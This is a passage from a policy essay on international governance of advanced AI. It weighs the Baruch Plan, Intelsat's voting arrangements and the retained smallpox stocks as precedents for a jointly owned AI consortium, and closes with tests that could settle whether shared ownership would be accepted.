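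The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have learned where its atomic plants were, which would have helped anyone planning to bomb them. Stalin had also committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. By mid-1946, the American government was also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

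Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality of power or Stalin's early death. The failure is therefore weak evidence against joint ownership itself, since a perfectly fair authority might have failed too. It is much better evidence that the order of steps matters. A government that lacks a decisive technology is unlikely to open its own programme to inspection while its rival keeps the finished product, and the rival will hesitate to disarm before it can see what the other side has.

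### Unequal shares with a date for revision

In Intelsat, the organisation MacAskill took as his model, the leading state, the United States, kept control at first and agreed to bargain again later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data.

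Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent. Together, later members could never hold more than 17 per cent. The founders' shares would shrink in proportion as others joined, but the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT managed the system.

On fourteen important kinds of decision the United States also needed other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then carry the decision with those three allies alone, so Europe could delay it but not block it. Most votes were unanimous.

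The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they had considered building a rival system and concluded that they lacked the technology. In return, the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent arrangements. Those arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and give every party a part in setting policy.

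The talks opened in Washington in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970 that became the basis for a draft, governments settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system. The United States thus lost its guaranteed majority within nine years of signing the interim terms, through a process it had promised to start. The agreement also added an assembly in which each country had one vote to the bodies with weighted votes, and management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. Members could set up regional satellite systems, which the interim terms had forbidden, if they followed an agreed procedure.

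This is the best precedent for beginning with unequal terms and revising them, but the United States had particular reasons to keep its word. It expected its technical lead to shrink, so it was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. It cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of satellites in high fixed orbits, which could serve poor countries as well as the busy Atlantic routes. It also needed foreign governments to build or permit ground stations, and to vote to reserve radio frequencies in a body where every state had one vote.

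An AI project might reverse all of these conditions. Forethought points out that if American dominance grew over time, the United States would have less reason to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Allies in the chip supply chain have more leverage at the start than they did over satellites, but, like the Netherlands, they would lose it over time. Early decisions would also be harder to reverse, since a vote in the ninth year could not undo a superintelligence built in the fifth.

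The satellite agreements did not require outsiders to renounce anything, either. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small and harmless. The American government had kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to favour one vote per state and feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to cause delay. Many of these countries later joined for the service. Intelsat is thus good evidence that states will join an organisation that another state dominates, but it does not show whether they would let that organisation alone hold a technology they wanted to build themselves.

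### The last stocks of smallpox

The smallpox virus is closer to a forbidden technology, because nearly every country has given it up and two have kept it. The World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated the disease through a campaign that the Soviet Union proposed in 1958 and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, later led. In 1978, a year after the last natural case occurred in Somalia, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox in a British university building that housed a research laboratory, and died. Her death made many governments more willing to give up their samples.

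Dozens of laboratories held the smallpox virus in the 1970s. The WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres, and by the early 1980s only four countries still had any. Britain then transferred its collection to the United States, and South Africa destroyed its own. That left the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection moved in 1994 to the Vector laboratory near Novosibirsk. No treaty named the two holders. The United States and the Soviet Union were the main partners in the eradication campaign, each had a suitable laboratory, and neither would have wanted the other to be the only holder.

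A WHO committee approves research that uses the live virus, and inspectors visit both laboratories every two years. The virus is kept in national buildings under national guard. The World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, decides the policy, but its resolutions on the subject are recommendations.

The arrangement was supposed to be temporary. A WHO committee recommended destroying the virus in 1986, and the organisation's advisers proposed destruction dates in 1993 and 1995, but both passed without action. In 1996 the assembly set the date at 30 June 1999. Shortly before that day President Clinton dropped American support for destruction, and the assembly allowed the two countries to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date.

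Both holders argue that scientists still need the live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests, in case someone has a hidden stock. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018. The fear of hidden stocks has some basis. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. If he was right, one of the two authorised holders was breaking the biological weapons convention at the time, and WHO oversight did not reveal it. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom at a US government research campus outside Washington.

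Iran, other Middle Eastern governments and many African ones have pressed for the destruction of the remaining smallpox virus stocks. They argue that an accident could bring back a disease that killed mainly in poor countries in its last decades, and that those countries would be the last to receive the new drugs. In 2011 the United States and Russia asked the World Health Assembly for a five-year postponement. Iran would not agree, and the assembly put off the question for three years. In 2014 it again failed to choose a date.

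Destroying the smallpox vials would now remove less of the danger than it once would have. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Advocates of keeping the vials say this shows that research must continue. Advocates of destruction reply that it removes a reason to keep them, since scientists could recreate the virus if they ever needed it. Both sides have used each new fact to support their case, and the virus remains in storage while they debate.

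The states that objected to the United States and Russia keeping smallpox virus have put up with it. No government is known to have started its own collection in protest, but none had much to gain from one, because the virus has no commercial use. States excluded from advanced AI would lose far more. The smallpox case also shows how weak shared oversight can be when national governments hold the exemption. The majority of WHO members could recommend, inspect and set dates for destroying the virus, but the United States and Russia controlled the stocks. In January 2025 President Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the WHO.

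### Three regimes compared

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares an international monopoly with the two main alternatives. The table summarises the comparison.

| Regime | Who could build the most advanced AI | What others would have to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with rules of use | A small club of states | Chips and other inputs moving to everyone else | Does too little if the club's own work stays dangerous |
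| Verified limits | Nobody beyond an agreed level | Work inside every country, including the strongest | Great powers have no record of accepting it |
| International monopoly | One international body | Large concentrations of computing power elsewhere | A state or group of states could capture the body |

They consider non-proliferation the easiest to establish, because it protects the position of the states that must enforce it. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But non-proliferation is enough only if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, neither gained much from another warhead. If each more powerful AI system continued to bring both a large advantage and a new risk, the states allowed to build them would keep racing one another.

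Verified limits would deal with that race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no case in which the major powers gave up developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They attribute the biological weapons ban to nuclear-armed states already having a more useful weapon. They also think limits could backfire by keeping many countries close to a breakthrough, so more would be tempted to cheat.

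Proponents argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody else had the means to build such a system, not judge what each permitted project was doing. A scientific agency might also lack the armed force to turn its knowledge into domination. That was a reasonable hope for a body that owned uranium but no bombers, but it is less reassuring for software, which can do harm through the networks its victims already use.

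Their main worry is capture, and they expect governments in the Global South to share it. They suggest two protections. A training run could require digital keys held by several major powers, and China and the United States might more readily give each other a key to a third party's data centre than to their own. The consortium could also put its data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if another seized control. The second protection needs no new technology, but only states with the necessary missiles could use it, so Brazil or Ghana would have to trust another state to strike on their behalf.

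Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to know which of the three is most feasible for AI.

### Votes, sites, latecomers and first moves

The historical cases differ from one another on four points that an AI consortium would also have to settle.

| | Baruch Plan | Intelsat | Smallpox stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | No veto over punishment, in a body with a large pro-American majority | Votes by use; American share about 60 per cent, then at most 40 | One state, one vote, on recommendations |
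| Where the facility stands | Plants spread among many countries | An American company ran the system at first; members could own ground stations | Atlanta and near Novosibirsk |
| Whether latecomers can join | Open in principle to all states | Yes, with limited votes at first | No new holders |
| What the leader gave up first | Very little | Nothing at first, its majority after nine years | Nothing |

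A country's influence over a consortium depends on where the facilities are as well as on its vote. Every WHO member has an equal vote on smallpox, but most have no practical control over the virus because it is held in other countries' laboratories. Intelsat's European members had smaller votes but more influence, because the system could not work without their ground stations. An excluded government should therefore ask what it could physically withhold or switch off if it lost a vote. In MacAskill's plan, only the nine founders would hold kill switches, so for most other countries the consortium would differ little from an exemption for nine states.

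A consortium's clearest advantage is that it can admit latecomers without starting a second project. A few exempt states can refuse newcomers on the ground that every extra developer adds to the danger, but a consortium cannot use that argument. If it still kept countries out, or admitted them without a real vote, they would have good reason to suspect its motives.

The first move is the hardest of the four to arrange. The Baruch Plan would have had the weaker side reveal its secrets first, and Intelsat put off the leader's concession until the system was working. Neither order suits a technology whose owner might become unbeatable before the exchange is complete. The leader could instead make its concession at the start, for instance by ending its national frontier training runs on the day the consortium opened and placing its largest data centres under keys held by other members. The American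 government would be giving up a lead it might not recover, and it would want China's largest data centres under the same keys that day.

Judging by these cases, joint ownership makes an exemption more legitimate only in the eyes of the other owners, and only to the extent that they can stop the project. The objection that nobody could control a superintelligence applies to a consortium as much as to a state.

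### Evidence that would decide it

Historians might still learn more about 1946, since Zaidi and Dafoe note that there is little work on the Soviet side compared with the American. The most useful discovery would be a record of Soviet leaders discussing what they would accept if the veto stayed and American bomb production stopped at once. If they would have refused even then, the plan's voting rules and timetable mattered less than its critics thought. Gromyko's recollection suggests they would have refused, but he was looking back after the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for forty years.

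The World Health Assembly could vote by majority at any time to set a firm date for destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks, even if the United States or Russia, which hold them, objected. If both complied, small states would have reason to believe that a powerful holder can obey an international body on a matter it considers important. If either refused, that would suggest that oversight lasts only as long as the holders agree with it.

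Diplomats could test whether an AI consortium is easier to accept by asking governments such as those of India, Brazil and Nigeria to respond to two offers with identical payments, access and inspections. One offer would come from a project owned by the United States, and the other from a consortium in which these governments had votes. If they gave both offers the same answer, their decision would depend on the terms rather than the ownership. If they accepted only the consortium's offer, negotiators could remove the votes, the keys and the foreign data centres from it one at a time to see which removal changed their minds.
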